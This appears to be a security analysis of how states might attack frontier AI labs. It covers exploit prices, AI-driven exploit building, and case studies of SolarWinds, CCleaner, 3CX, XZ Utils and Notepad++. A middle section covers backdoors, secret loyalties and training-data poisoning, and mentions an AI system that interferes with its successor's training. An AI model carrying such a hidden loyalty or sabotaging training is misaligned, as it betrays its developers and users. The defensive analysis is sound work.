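Phone exploits have become much more expensive. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, recorded top prices of $2.5 million for Android and $2 million for the iPhone at Zerodium, then a leading broker. Crowdfense's top offer was $3 million that year. By 2024 it was $9 million, for an exploit that arrives by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. RAND's upper estimate of $2.5 million for a single zero-day is therefore out of date. Software makers compete for the same discoveries, and Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in October 2025.

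These figures are advertised offers to sellers, and a customer may pay something quite different. The Russian broker Operation Zero once offered $20 million for phone exploits when its rivals advertised at most about $3 million. According to SecurityWeek, its chief executive said the rivals were probably paying more than they advertised. Besides the exploit, an operation needs staff and infrastructure.

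For a lab, the cheap exploits in the table matter more than the expensive ones. A phone exploit costs as much as the whole hypothetical upstream operation, but opens only one person's phone. A flaw in a firewall or remote-access device can open a company's network for $100,000. Even if it worked only half the time, the exploit would cost $200,000 per foothold, before staff costs. TrendAI concludes that such flaws are "affordable enough to burn" and underpriced for the access they give. Its evidence is that brokers offer 20 to 40 times the prizes at its own hacking contests for phone exploits, but only two to five times the prizes for exploits of home and small-office devices. The low price could also mean that such flaws are plentiful and easy to find, which would still put a lab that relies on these devices at risk.

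Prices for insiders are harder to find because they usually become public only when someone is caught. One figure comes from the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, which announced the sentencing of Peter Williams on February 24, 2026. Over three years, Williams stole eight components of hacking tools from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million. CyberScoop identifies the buyer as Operation Zero, which the US Treasury sanctioned the same day.

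The court ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, so each component brought in about $160,000 to $500,000, while the theft cost the employer $35 million. The invented $2 million for an insider lies between the two totals, but this is weak support for it because Williams sold an exploit maker's finished products, and the case doesn't show what a lab employee would charge for training methods or model weights. The case does show that one route can enable another, since a state can buy the tools for a direct intrusion from an insider at a different company.

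### How AI changed the price of intrusion in 2026

AI models have made part of this work far cheaper. The clearest measurements concern N-days, flaws that a vendor has disclosed and fixed but that remain open on machines without the fix. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that these can be more dangerous than zero-days because the fix itself shows an attacker where the flaw was. The attacker can then exploit it until everyone has updated, a period called the patch gap.

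The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave the company's models recent fixes published after the models' training data ended. One test used 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about twelve hours, while Claude Opus 4.8 built two. The first was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the corrected browser, according to The Decoder. A company that installed every update on the day of its release would still have been exposed for those 18 days.

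In the second test, Mythos worked on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without access to its source code. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), from the news site Axios, reports that Mythos could crash the system with 18 of the 21 flaws. It also built eight different exploits, the slowest of which took 5.7 hours. The eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

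Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a flaw that does the same job on Windows, but it is buying a secret that might stay useful for years. The $2,000 exploit works only on machines that haven't been updated. Both require the attacker to be on the machine already. Anthropic acknowledged that turning the exploits into a real campaign would take further work, but concluded, as quoted by SecurityWeek, that the constraint on such attacks is "now just a few thousand dollars and API access".

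Even SL3's two-day limit for critical fixes to employees' devices is more than eight times as long as Mythos needed for its slowest Windows exploit. A lab could meet that limit and still be exposed to an attacker who needed neither rare skill nor much money. The lab can patch faster, but it also has to design its network assuming that some machines will be vulnerable on any given day.

Unknown flaws have also become cheaper to find. Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The runs cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, which is well under $1,000 per finding. One was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine, though crashing a machine doesn't give an attacker access to it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test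 in which Mythos turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 181 of 250 attempts. The researchers had removed the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains a break-in, so a real attacker would have had more to do.

Newer AI models are finding far more software flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes that through most of 2025 people reported AI-discovered flaws in single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 after its release in February 2026, and Mythos found thousands of serious ones. Epoch AI, a research group, cautions that spending may explain part of the jump, since Anthropic's programme for hunting flaws with partner companies involved up to $100 million in credits. This makes some difference to the cost of an attack, because a gang could afford the $2,000 exploits but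 not a result that took $100 million of computing. Attackers have begun to use these methods too. According to Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure*, Google has documented the first zero-day it believes someone built with AI.

In the formula, cheap exploits lower both the fixed cost and the cost per target of direct intrusion. They should also lower the fixed cost of an upstream operation, because it often starts with a break-in at the supplier. They have little effect on the price of recruiting an insider, so that route becomes relatively more expensive.

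Faster discovery of flaws with AI would help attackers who have no zero-days, but it would hurt states that already hold a stock of them. A 2017 RAND study put the median time between an exploit developer's discovery of a flaw and an outsider's discovery of the same flaw at five years. A $1 million exploit that a state uses on ten targets a year costs $20,000 per target if it lasts five years, but $200,000 if defenders with AI tools find the flaw after six months. Exploits also keep working until the flaws are patched, and when Anthropic described Mythos's discoveries, more than 99 percent of them were still unpatched.

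### From a foothold to the asset

The cheapest foothold isn't always the best value. Suppose the state wants model weights, and has a 10 percent chance of reaching them from a poisoned package on some employee's laptop and a 60 percent chance through a recruit chosen for their access. These chances are also invented. Dividing the two-lab costs of $2.8 million and $2.9 million by them gives $28 million and $4.8 million per successful theft. The gap would be much narrower for insights, which laptops often hold.

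The table below shows how close each route usually brings an attacker to each goal. The entries are judgements based on how labs store and use these assets, and a particular lab's defences could change any of them.

| Route | Copying weights | Copying insights | Changing the training process or the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | Usually distant, unless the attacker corrupts the software or hardware that runs the model | Close: developers' machines hold code and notes, and vendors hold plans and data | Close: the lab installs the altered component or trains on the altered data itself |
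| Direct intrusion | Distant: several more steps, then terabytes to move | Moderate: documents, messages and code are often within reach | Distant: the attacker still needs permission to make changes |
| Credential theft | Depends on the owner; few accounts can read weights | Close: the attacker sees what the owner sees | Moderate: changes carry a trusted name, but a second reviewer may stop them |
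| Insider | Close for the few with access, though output limits slow them | Closest: they know which ideas matter and can remember them | Close: altering code and data may be their job |

RAND's experts warned that a few people in engineering operations, legal or compliance teams may have emergency access that bypasses the normal controls, sometimes including encryption keys. Because of that access, a stolen login from the legal department could be worth more to an attacker than one from a researcher, and some of the people who hold it aren't technically skilled. Direct intrusion can also get an attacker close to the models when the flaw is in AI software. RAND describes flaws in Ray, a framework many AI companies use to run their computing, that attackers used to compromise models and steal computing power.

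Suppliers and insiders suit tampering for two reasons. A lab accepts changes from them every day, so they have the write access a tamperer needs. A tamperer also loses more from discovery than a thief does, because the lab can retrain the model or restore an earlier version. Tampering therefore belongs in the large-loss column of the earlier table, where a wide upstream operation did worst. This suggests a tamperer would do better with a supplier that has few customers, or one well-placed insider, than with a popular package that thousands of companies install.

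### Backdoors and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for IAPS, gives the fullest argument that states will want to tamper with AI models. It defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes and distinguishes two kinds of attack on it. Sabotage makes a model worse, for example less capable or slower, and a developer can usually detect it with ordinary performance tests. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker.

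Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion. A general political bias is the least worrying, because evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. A backdoor stays dormant until the model meets a particular phrase or context, so tests that don't include the trigger will miss it. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests in many situations without any trigger and hides this. They thought the models of the time weren't capable enough for a secret loyalty, but that later ones soon might be.

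Their argument centres on an imagined attack set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal logins from several engineers at an AI company and learn how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with material that the filters will accept. The company trains a coding agent on it, and the agent begins to put subtle flaws into American software. Nobody notices for nine months. By then banks, defence contractors and government agencies have used the agent, and nobody can tell which of their code is safe.

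The formula shows why this route is attractive, since the attackers pay once and the targets served include everyone who uses the agent. If the operation cost $50 million and gave them access to a thousand organisations, each foothold would cost $50,000 before any follow-on work. A lab in this position is both a victim of a supply-chain compromise and a compromised supplier itself, with more customers than almost any software vendor.

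The attackers in the scenario also never change anything inside the lab. They steal information about the filters, which is an algorithmic insight, and tamper from outside. Protecting insights therefore also protects integrity. Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting knowledge of the filters among teams, though they admit this slows the work and gives great power to the few people who know the whole system.

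Banerjee and Aarne expect attackers to rely mainly on poisoned training data, and the route depends on the kind of data. Labs collect much of the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage, from the public internet. An outsider can poison that data but can't control whether the lab selects the poisoned text or what effect it has. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". Post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, mostly uses private data, which they say attackers can generally reach only with inside access, except through user feedback. That exception seems too narrow, since they also advise special scrutiny of data that labs buy from outside companies, and a corrupted data vendor could reach post-training without an insider at the lab.

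Their calculation about filters starts from Anthropic researchers' finding that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of size. If a filter catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker needs about 250,000 of them for 250 to get through. For a model with five trillion parameters, that would be roughly 0.0003 percent of the training text. If the filter catches only 99 percent, the attacker needs about 25,000. Better filters force an attacker to plant more documents, but the number is still tiny compared with what labs collect.

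This depends on a large extrapolation, because a five-trillion-parameter model is nearly 400 times bigger than the largest in the experiment. Banerjee and Aarne cite another study, which found that larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster than smaller ones across 24 models. That supports the direction of their argument, but not the exact number at that scale. The calculation also assumes that the lab trains on everything its filters let through.

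A second objection is that the evidence is strongest for the least valuable attacks. Banerjee and Aarne's real-world example is a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories that later allowed users to get past the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model. One person did this with no inside access, but getting past safety rules is worth much less to an attacker than a model that works for a foreign government. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether public data could instil a secret loyalty, since that may require more precise changes than an outsider can make. If so, the most dangerous form of tampering would need an insider, a data vendor or a deep intrusion, and would cost far more than the 250-document figure suggests.

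The attacker must also decide how often a trigger should fire. A trigger that fires often will reach many victims, but the lab's own tests are more likely to set it off. A rarer one is harder to detect but reaches fewer targets, which pushes the cost per foothold back up.

Banerjee and Aarne thought states were unlikely to attempt sabotage at the level of AI capability when they wrote, but they expect this to change as AI becomes important to weapons and infrastructure, since states have sabotaged both before. They still rank states as the most likely attackers, ahead of insiders, whom they consider only moderately likely to act because severe legal penalties deter them. Ranking the attackers doesn't settle which route a state would use, since a state may recruit an insider.

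They dismiss financially motivated criminals, arguing that altering a model pays less than stealing it or using ransomware. They consider one profitable scheme, biasing the models that investors consult and trading ahead of the results, but judge it too uncertain and too visible to regulators. This seems right for models, but criminals may have better reasons to tamper with a lab's other software, which can carry malware to its users.

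Two of their potential tamperers would defeat much of an ordinary insider programme. One is a senior executive, who can often override security controls and justify unusual access. A chief executive, for example, might want a model loyal to them personally. The other is an AI system that has acquired goals its developers didn't intend and interferes with the training of its successor. Some of the same measures apply to such a system, though it isn't an insider in the usual sense. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve each change to training data and each new deployment, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. They also want labs to check cryptographic fingerprints of the weights, so that nobody can swap in a different model unnoticed. That check is useless if the training data was poisoned from the start, because the fingerprint would match the corrupted model.

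Even a lab that accepts the argument may not pay for the defences. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, observes that if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition adds to the problem, since a lab that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't may fall behind them. Banerjee and Aarne accept that a company's reputation would suffer if such a backdoor were discovered, but think this is too weak an incentive to produce the necessary research. A stolen model can hurt a lab's business as soon as a competitor uses it, so labs have a stronger commercial reason to guard against theft than against tampering.

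## SolarWinds: a state supply-chain operation from start to discovery

One of the best-documented upstream operations compromised SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their own networks. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid a backdoor in Orion's updates and used it to spy on US government agencies and technology companies. Investigators reconstructed enough of the operation that some real figures can be compared with the invented ones in the cost model.

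### From first access to the tampered update

The intruders had entered SolarWinds' network by January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office. Liang and Kerttunen, in *SolarWinds*, report that by that month the intruders controlled an employee's remote-access account, but not how they obtained it. Nobody has established how they got in. SolarWinds named three likely explanations: a zero-day in another company's product, guessed passwords, or a deceptive message to an employee. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. The supply-chain compromise seems to have begun with a direct intrusion or credential theft at the supplier.

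The intruders spent the first months studying the company. They read staff email and moved files that SolarWinds believes held source code for Orion and other products. Another file may have contained customer records, including the internet addresses from which customers downloaded software. Those records would have helped the intruders work out which customers used Orion.

CrowdStrike, a security firm that SolarWinds hired to investigate, dated the first change to Orion to September 12, 2019. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* describes the change as code that checked what kind of processor a computer had and did nothing else. The altered version reached customers in a release that October, which showed the intruders that they could change the product without SolarWinds noticing. They inserted the backdoor, known as SUNBURST, on February 20, 2020.

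The attackers did this without changing SolarWinds' stored source code, so a programmer checking that code would have found nothing wrong. Before software ships, an automated build process turns source code into the program that customers run. A hidden tool waited for an Orion build to begin and swapped in one altered file, and SolarWinds then signed the result as genuine. Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the tool had safeguards to keep builds from failing, since a failure might have alerted the developers.

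SolarWinds sent out the tampered updates between March and June 2020, and up to 18,000 of Orion's roughly 33,000 customers downloaded one. The SVR then removed its access to the build process. Chesney (2021) suggests in *SolarWinds and the Holiday Bear Campaign* that the SVR had reached enough customers and didn't want to risk someone at SolarWinds discovering the whole campaign.

### Choosing about a hundred victims from 18,000

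After a customer installed the update, the implant did nothing for up to two weeks. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security firm FireEye, explained at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021) that anyone who noticed odd network traffic would be unlikely to connect it with an update installed 11 days earlier. The implant then looked for nearly 50 security products and disabled those it could. After that, it contacted the attackers with a short message that looked like Orion's normal traffic and helped them identify the organisation. They could then leave the implant alone, remove it or send more malware. Chesney writes that they often removed it.

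Anne Neuberger, who led the government's response, said at a White House briefing that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021). That is about 0.6 percent of the organisations that downloaded the update. Many of the companies made technology that the attackers could have used to reach further victims. Liang and Kerttunen also count six EU institutions and a few British public bodies among the victims.

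SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had used its product to hack fewer than 100 customers. Some customers had downloaded the update without installing it, and others ran Orion on servers with no internet access, where the implant couldn't contact its operators. The SVR apparently had no interest in most of the rest.

Being selective made the operation much harder to discover. A dormant implant gives defenders little to notice, but in a follow-on compromise the attackers have to bring in new malware, use stolen logins and copy files. Suppose, for illustration, that each follow-on compromise independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the campaign. The attackers would have about a 90 percent chance of staying hidden with 100 victims, but almost none with 18,000. They also used different internet addresses for each victim, so a company that found one couldn't help the others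 by sharing it.

Secrecy may not have been the SVR's only reason for exploiting so few customers. In testimony reported in Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network*, Mandia said the intruders spent three hours on FireEye's systems one day, then left for a week. He thought they were busy with 60 to 100 other organisations. If people had to run each follow-on compromise by hand, the SVR could not have exploited thousands of customers anyway.

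It also targeted FireEye, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, which was risky because all three sell security products and so were more likely than most companies to notice an intruder.

### Missed warnings and discovery

At least three organisations noticed something suspicious before FireEye did. The US Justice Department saw irregular activity by May 2020 and told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, but not the National Security Agency. In July the security firm Volexity traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what it thought might be a bad SolarWinds update. It cleaned up the client's network but thought it had too little evidence to report.

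Palo Alto Networks came closer to discovering the operation. Its Orion server contacted the attackers on September 29, and six days later they sent further malware, which the company's security software blocked because of how it behaved. Palo Alto Networks told SolarWinds, but thought the attack was isolated.

FireEye discovered the campaign after a member of its security team noticed in November 2020 that an employee seemed to have two phones registered on the network. The team member called the employee, who had not registered the second phone. Almost 100 investigators then followed every lead they could find, and the earliest remaining evidence of the break-in led them to an Orion server. The update on that server contained 18,000 files. FireEye converted the update's programs back into more than a million lines of low-level code and found the implant there.

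FireEye announced on December 8 that it had been breached, told SolarWinds about the implant on December 12, and made the wider campaign public the next day. AI tools that analyse compiled programs could probably shorten such a search today, but investigators would still need a reason to suspect the update.

FireEye and Palo Alto Networks both caught the follow-on activity, but neither noticed the implant when it arrived. A lab that closely monitors its accounts for misuse could therefore discover a supply-chain compromise that its checks on incoming software missed.

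The intruders went undetected at SolarWinds for almost two years, though they had left the build process about six months before the discovery. Customers who installed the first tampered updates had the implant for up to nine months. The same attackers sometimes stayed hidden longer without using Orion. DomainTools' *Continuous Eruption* cites several cases investigated by Volexity in which they went undetected for several years.

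### Attribution to the SVR

On January 5, 2021, US agencies said the operation was likely Russian in origin. On April 15, the US government formally attributed it to the SVR with high confidence and announced sanctions against targets including six Russian technology companies. Britain and other allies supported the attribution, and Russia denied involvement.

The public technical evidence for attributing the attack to Russia is thinner than the government's confidence suggests. CrowdStrike found that the attackers had removed the traces that usually help identify a programmer, and told the senators that it could neither corroborate nor contradict the attribution. FireEye compared the evidence with 17 years of its own cases and concluded that it was most consistent with Russian behaviour and not very consistent with that of China, Iran or North Korea. The government may have relied on unpublished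 intelligence.

When the operation was discovered, the SVR lost a valuable tool and faced the sanctions. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told NPR that the attackers could have adapted the tool's code for many other software products. SolarWinds published details of the tool so that other companies could check their own build processes for it, which made the tool much less useful to the SVR.

### How many people it took

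Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that at least 1,000 very skilled engineers had worked on the operation. Microsoft based this number on an estimate of how many people the engineering steps it had seen would have required.

Errata Security (2021), a blog by a veteran hacker and software developer, argued that the attack probably took fewer than 100 engineers. In the writer's view, Microsoft had estimated how many a large company would need to reproduce the work, which takes about ten times as much effort as doing it the first time. The attackers had no specification to meet, so they could write whatever worked and build on each lucky break.

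Neither estimate is very reliable. The lower one is Microsoft's number divided by ten, a rule of thumb from the writer's own experience, so the two aren't independent. Microsoft was a victim, and the attackers had gone after its customers' cloud accounts, so it had some reason to describe them as formidable. It also counted everything it had seen, which may have included more than the work on Orion. The estimates can't be turned into a budget because they don't include how long anyone worked.

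The difference between the estimates still matters for defence. Errata Security's estimate corresponds to RAND's OC4 and Microsoft's to OC5, and states run far more OC4 operations than OC5 ones. If Errata Security is right, a frontier lab should expect to face operations like this one fairly often.

Other evidence points towards the lower figure. The attackers rented ordinary servers from American companies and, for the follow-on work, adapted Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals also use. Their visits to FireEye were short. But the operation lasted longer than the single year that RAND allows for OC4, and the build tool took unusual skill and care. Both estimates date from 2021, and attackers with current AI models would probably need fewer programmers for the same work.

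The effort spent finding the implant is better documented. FireEye put roughly 100 people on its investigation, almost as many as Errata Security's upper estimate for the whole attacking team.

### What the attackers took

Mandia described a consistent order of theft. The attackers first took the keys and tokens that let them log in as employees, then email and documents belonging to particular people, and then whatever made the victim useful, often source code or software.

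The attackers stole the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences and looked for information about its government customers. Microsoft admitted that they had viewed some of its source code. News reports collected by Liang and Kerttunen describe the theft of information on US counter-intelligence investigations, sanctions policy towards Russians and the response to COVID-19. ChannelE2E cites an Associated Press report that the attackers also reached email accounts of the head of the Department of Homeland Security and of staff who hunted foreign hackers.

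There is no public evidence that the attackers destroyed data or disabled systems, although they could have done so. In February 2021 Neuberger said the government had not yet ruled out that they had deleted or manipulated data. Senator Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, said everything seen so far pointed to an intelligence operation.

Investigators may never know everything the attackers took. The White House assumed, as a worst case rather than a finding, that they had probably obtained any file or email on a compromised network. Many affected public bodies lacked the network logs needed to reconstruct the theft, and GAO found that agencies had preserved their data unevenly, which limited the evidence they could collect.

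### Victims reached without Orion

In early 2021 Brandon Wales, CISA's acting director, told *The Wall Street Journal* that about 30 percent of the victims CISA had identified had no direct connection to SolarWinds. A CISA spokesperson confirmed to SecurityWeek that this was true of "significant numbers" of victims in both government and business.

According to Mandia, the most common alternative was password spraying, in which attackers try common or previously leaked passwords on many accounts. MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023) also lists phishing, stolen tokens and break-ins at companies that manage cloud services for others. In one case the attackers used compromised certificates from Mimecast, an email security company, to enter its customers' systems. Malwarebytes, another security company, said the attackers got in by abusing applications with privileged access to its Microsoft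 cloud services. According to Techzine's *DHS says SolarWinds hack was far more widespread than first thought*, Malwarebytes lost only a limited set of internal emails.

If Wales's 30 percent is applied to the White House's total of about 109 victims, the attackers would have reached about 33 by other means and 76 through Orion. The 76 fits SolarWinds' estimate of fewer than 100, but the numbers come from separate counts, and the 30 percent comes from one official's interview early in the investigation. A victim with no direct connection to SolarWinds may also have had an indirect one, if the attackers had first used Orion to break into a company that served it.

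The figure still shows that the SVR could reach this kind of target without a tampered product, but not that it could have reached the other 70 percent that way, since some of them might have resisted passwords and phishing. Orion's main advantage was probably that it gave the attackers thousands of footholds from which to pick the most valuable. The SVR also kept using simpler methods, and later got into Microsoft's corporate email with a password attack.

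### What carries over to a frontier lab

Mandia suspected that the attackers had started with the organisations they wanted to reach, then listed perhaps five to ten suppliers that could get them in. SolarWinds made this easier by publishing a customer list on its website, which two analysts speaking to NPR compared to a shopping list. Even if a frontier lab doesn't use Orion or anything like it, an attacker could take the same approach with cloud providers, code libraries and data vendors. Because there are only a few frontier labs, a supplier with far fewer customers than SolarWinds would probably suit such an attacker better.

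The SVR's methods would work well for stealing algorithmic insights. The agency took email, documents and source code from carefully chosen people, and at FireEye it needed only brief periods of access.

An attacker with this much time might even be able to copy model weights. If intruders spent three hours a week on a lab's network for nine months, roughly the pattern at FireEye, they would have to move about 26 gigabytes a week to copy a one-terabyte model, at a speed many home internet connections can manage. The lab's best chance of stopping the theft would be to notice the traffic or cap it with output limits like those RAND suggested.

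Controlling outgoing connections would also have stopped the implant. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, told Senator Ron Wyden that it had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the malware couldn't contact the attackers. SolarWinds' chief executive confirmed that Orion didn't need the internet for its regular work. A lab can apply the same rule to many internal tools without knowing which are corrupted, but not to cloud services, which run on someone else's computers.

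The method of tampering is harder for a lab to defend against. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt all three in the same way. A lab could do this for its apps and coding tools, but it would be impractical for a model because training is expensive and even two untampered runs would not produce identical weights. For models, a lab has to rely more on protecting the training process and its data.

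We can't estimate a success rate for supply-chain attacks from this one operation. It became public because one employee noticed an extra phone, and similar operations may still be hidden. Others may have failed unnoticed, including attempts on other suppliers on the list that Mandia imagined. To check the cost model's 0.9 chance of success, investigators would need to know how many suppliers the SVR tried to corrupt, which only the SVR knows.

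## Other state operations: upstream and direct routes compared

SolarWinds was one operation by one service, so it can't show which route states prefer. Six other operations give a broader picture. In four of them, attackers corrupted software their victims used: CCleaner, 3CX, XZ Utils and Notepad++. The other two were attacks on Microsoft, one with a stolen signing key and one with a guessed password. Investigators link five of the six to China, North Korea or Russia, with varying confidence. The exception is XZ Utils, where the public evidence leads only to an alias.

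### CCleaner: 40 computers out of 2.27 million

CCleaner is a free program that clears unneeded files from computers. Intruders were already on the network of its maker, Piriform, when the security company Avast bought Piriform on July 18, 2017. According to Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018), the intruders had put malware on Piriform's computers by March 12 and tampered with the server that built CCleaner by early July. TechSpot's *Avast reveals how attackers compromised CCleaner last year* reports that they entered through a remote-access account, using a login that may have leaked earlier.

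The tampered version of CCleaner reached 2.27 million customers. It sent the attackers basic facts about each computer, such as its name and installed programs. Avast later recovered the attackers' database with help from US law enforcement. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* reports that 1,646,536 computers had contacted the attackers' server and that 40, all belonging to technology and telecommunications companies, had received further malware. The attackers therefore sent further malware to about one installation in 57,000, compared with roughly one in 165 for SolarWinds.

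The attackers had drawn up a list of targets in advance, but the server's logs suggest that they also chose some from the companies whose computers had connected to the server. They showed interest in internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars. Compromising any of these could have led to another supply-chain attack.

Cisco Talos (2017), Cisco's security research group, found the malware and told Avast on September 13, about a month after customers began installing it. Avast also found a remote-control tool and a keystroke recorder on four of Piriform's own computers. It believes the attackers meant to put the same tool on customers' machines, but has no evidence that they did. The attackers are therefore known to have gained 40 footholds, but no theft from customers has been confirmed.

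Avast cautioned that an attacker could have planted the several clues pointing to China. The operators logged in to their servers 100 times, mostly on weekdays and at hours that best fitted a working day in Russia, Central Asia or India. Avast later named Axiom, a Chinese group, as the likely attacker, partly because researchers associate the remote-control tool with it.

In 2019 an intruder entered Avast's network, probably in another attempt to compromise CCleaner. Binary Defense, a security firm, reports that the intruder used stolen credentials and a temporary remote-access profile that should not have been active and did not require two-factor authentication. Avast checked six months of past releases and found no tampering, and its security chief told Dark Reading (2019) that the attack had not got beyond its early stages. Failed attacks on suppliers seldom become public, so this case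 is useful evidence that the upstream route can fail even after an intruder gets into the supplier's network.

### 3CX: one corrupted supplier leads to another

The attack on 3CX, which makes business telephone software, began with another company's program. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a tool for financial traders, on a personal computer. X_TRADER's maker, Trading Technologies, had reportedly retired the program in 2020 but still offered it for download. The copy on its website contained malware and carried the company's valid signature. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* describes how the attackers stole the employee's 3CX login, entered 3CX's network two days later, and eventually reached the systems that built its Windows and Mac apps.

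Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, linked the attackers to North Korea with high confidence. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* calls the incident the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise setting off another. TechTarget reported that Trading Technologies said it had not been able to verify Mandiant's account.

3CX had more than 600,000 customers with 12 million users, but the attack affected only some of those customers' systems. The attackers then concentrated on defence and cryptocurrency companies. Nobody has published a full count of victims.

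The dates are also uncertain. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers saw the Trading Technologies website serving malware in February 2022. The security firm Todyl says it first detected the tampered 3CX update on March 22, 2023, and 3CX confirmed the problem eight days later. The attackers may therefore have worked on the operation for more than a year.

A frontier lab could approve every program on its own machines and still be vulnerable to this attack, because the corrupted program ran on an employee's personal computer. The attackers stole a company login from that computer, so a hardware security key might have stopped them.

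### XZ Utils: two years as a volunteer

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a harmless improvement, followed by others. In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand the project over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby.

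By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and began publishing releases in March 2023. The release of February 24, 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected Linux servers without logging in. Jia Tan then lobbied Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, to adopt the new version quickly.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident, Duo reports, and warned the distributions on March 28, 33 days after the release. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* lists Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux among those that had carried the tampered version. It reached only test versions of Fedora and Debian, and there are no known victims.

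The attacker spent 28 months preparing a backdoor that an unrelated change nearly made useless. On February 29, another developer proposed a routine cleanup of a different Linux component that would have cut the connection the backdoor relied on, and the project accepted the change on March 5. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that news of the plan had made the attacker hurry. The cost model in an earlier section gave upstream operations a 0.9 chance of success, which looks high for an operation that depends on software the attacker doesn't control.

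Within the XZ project, Jia Tan was a placed insider, much like the agents RAND describes under candidate placement, except that no employer interviewed Jia Tan or checked a passport. A lab that screens its own staff carefully still runs code from projects where anyone can earn the same trust by doing good work for long enough.

### Notepad++: tampered updates for chosen users

Attackers hijacked updates to Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, while avoiding mass exposure. According to The Hacker News (2026), they compromised the company that hosted the project's website and, from June 2025, redirected update requests from certain users to their own servers, which sent back malware. Older versions of the program didn't check updates thoroughly enough to detect the substitution. The security firm Rapid7 attributed the operation with medium confidence to Lotus Blossom, a group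 linked to China.

After the project disclosed the hijacking on February 2, 2026, the security company Kaspersky checked its records. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) identifies attacks on about a dozen machines between July and October 2025. They belonged to a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador, an IT service provider in Vietnam, and individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia. Kaspersky's software blocked these attacks as they happened, but others succeeded. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that Beaumont said in early December he knew of three organisations where intruders had got in through Notepad++. All three had interests in East Asia.

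The attackers changed their malware, servers and delivery methods about once a month. Kaspersky (2026) warned that organisations which had searched only for the October malware could have missed earlier infections. It also couldn't rule out other infections that nobody had found.

Unlike the SolarWinds and CCleaner attackers, the Notepad++ attackers didn't leave malware with thousands of customers they had no interest in. Most Notepad++ users probably never received anything harmful. Under the cost model, the attackers kept the low cost per target of an upstream attack without most of the added risk of exposure.

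### Storm-0558: a signing key that opened any mailbox

In May and June 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for signing login tokens, and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government mailboxes too.

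The group could therefore have read almost any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. It picked 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft thinks the group limited itself to avoid detection.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped after this caused a large outage, and it had no system to warn staff about old keys.

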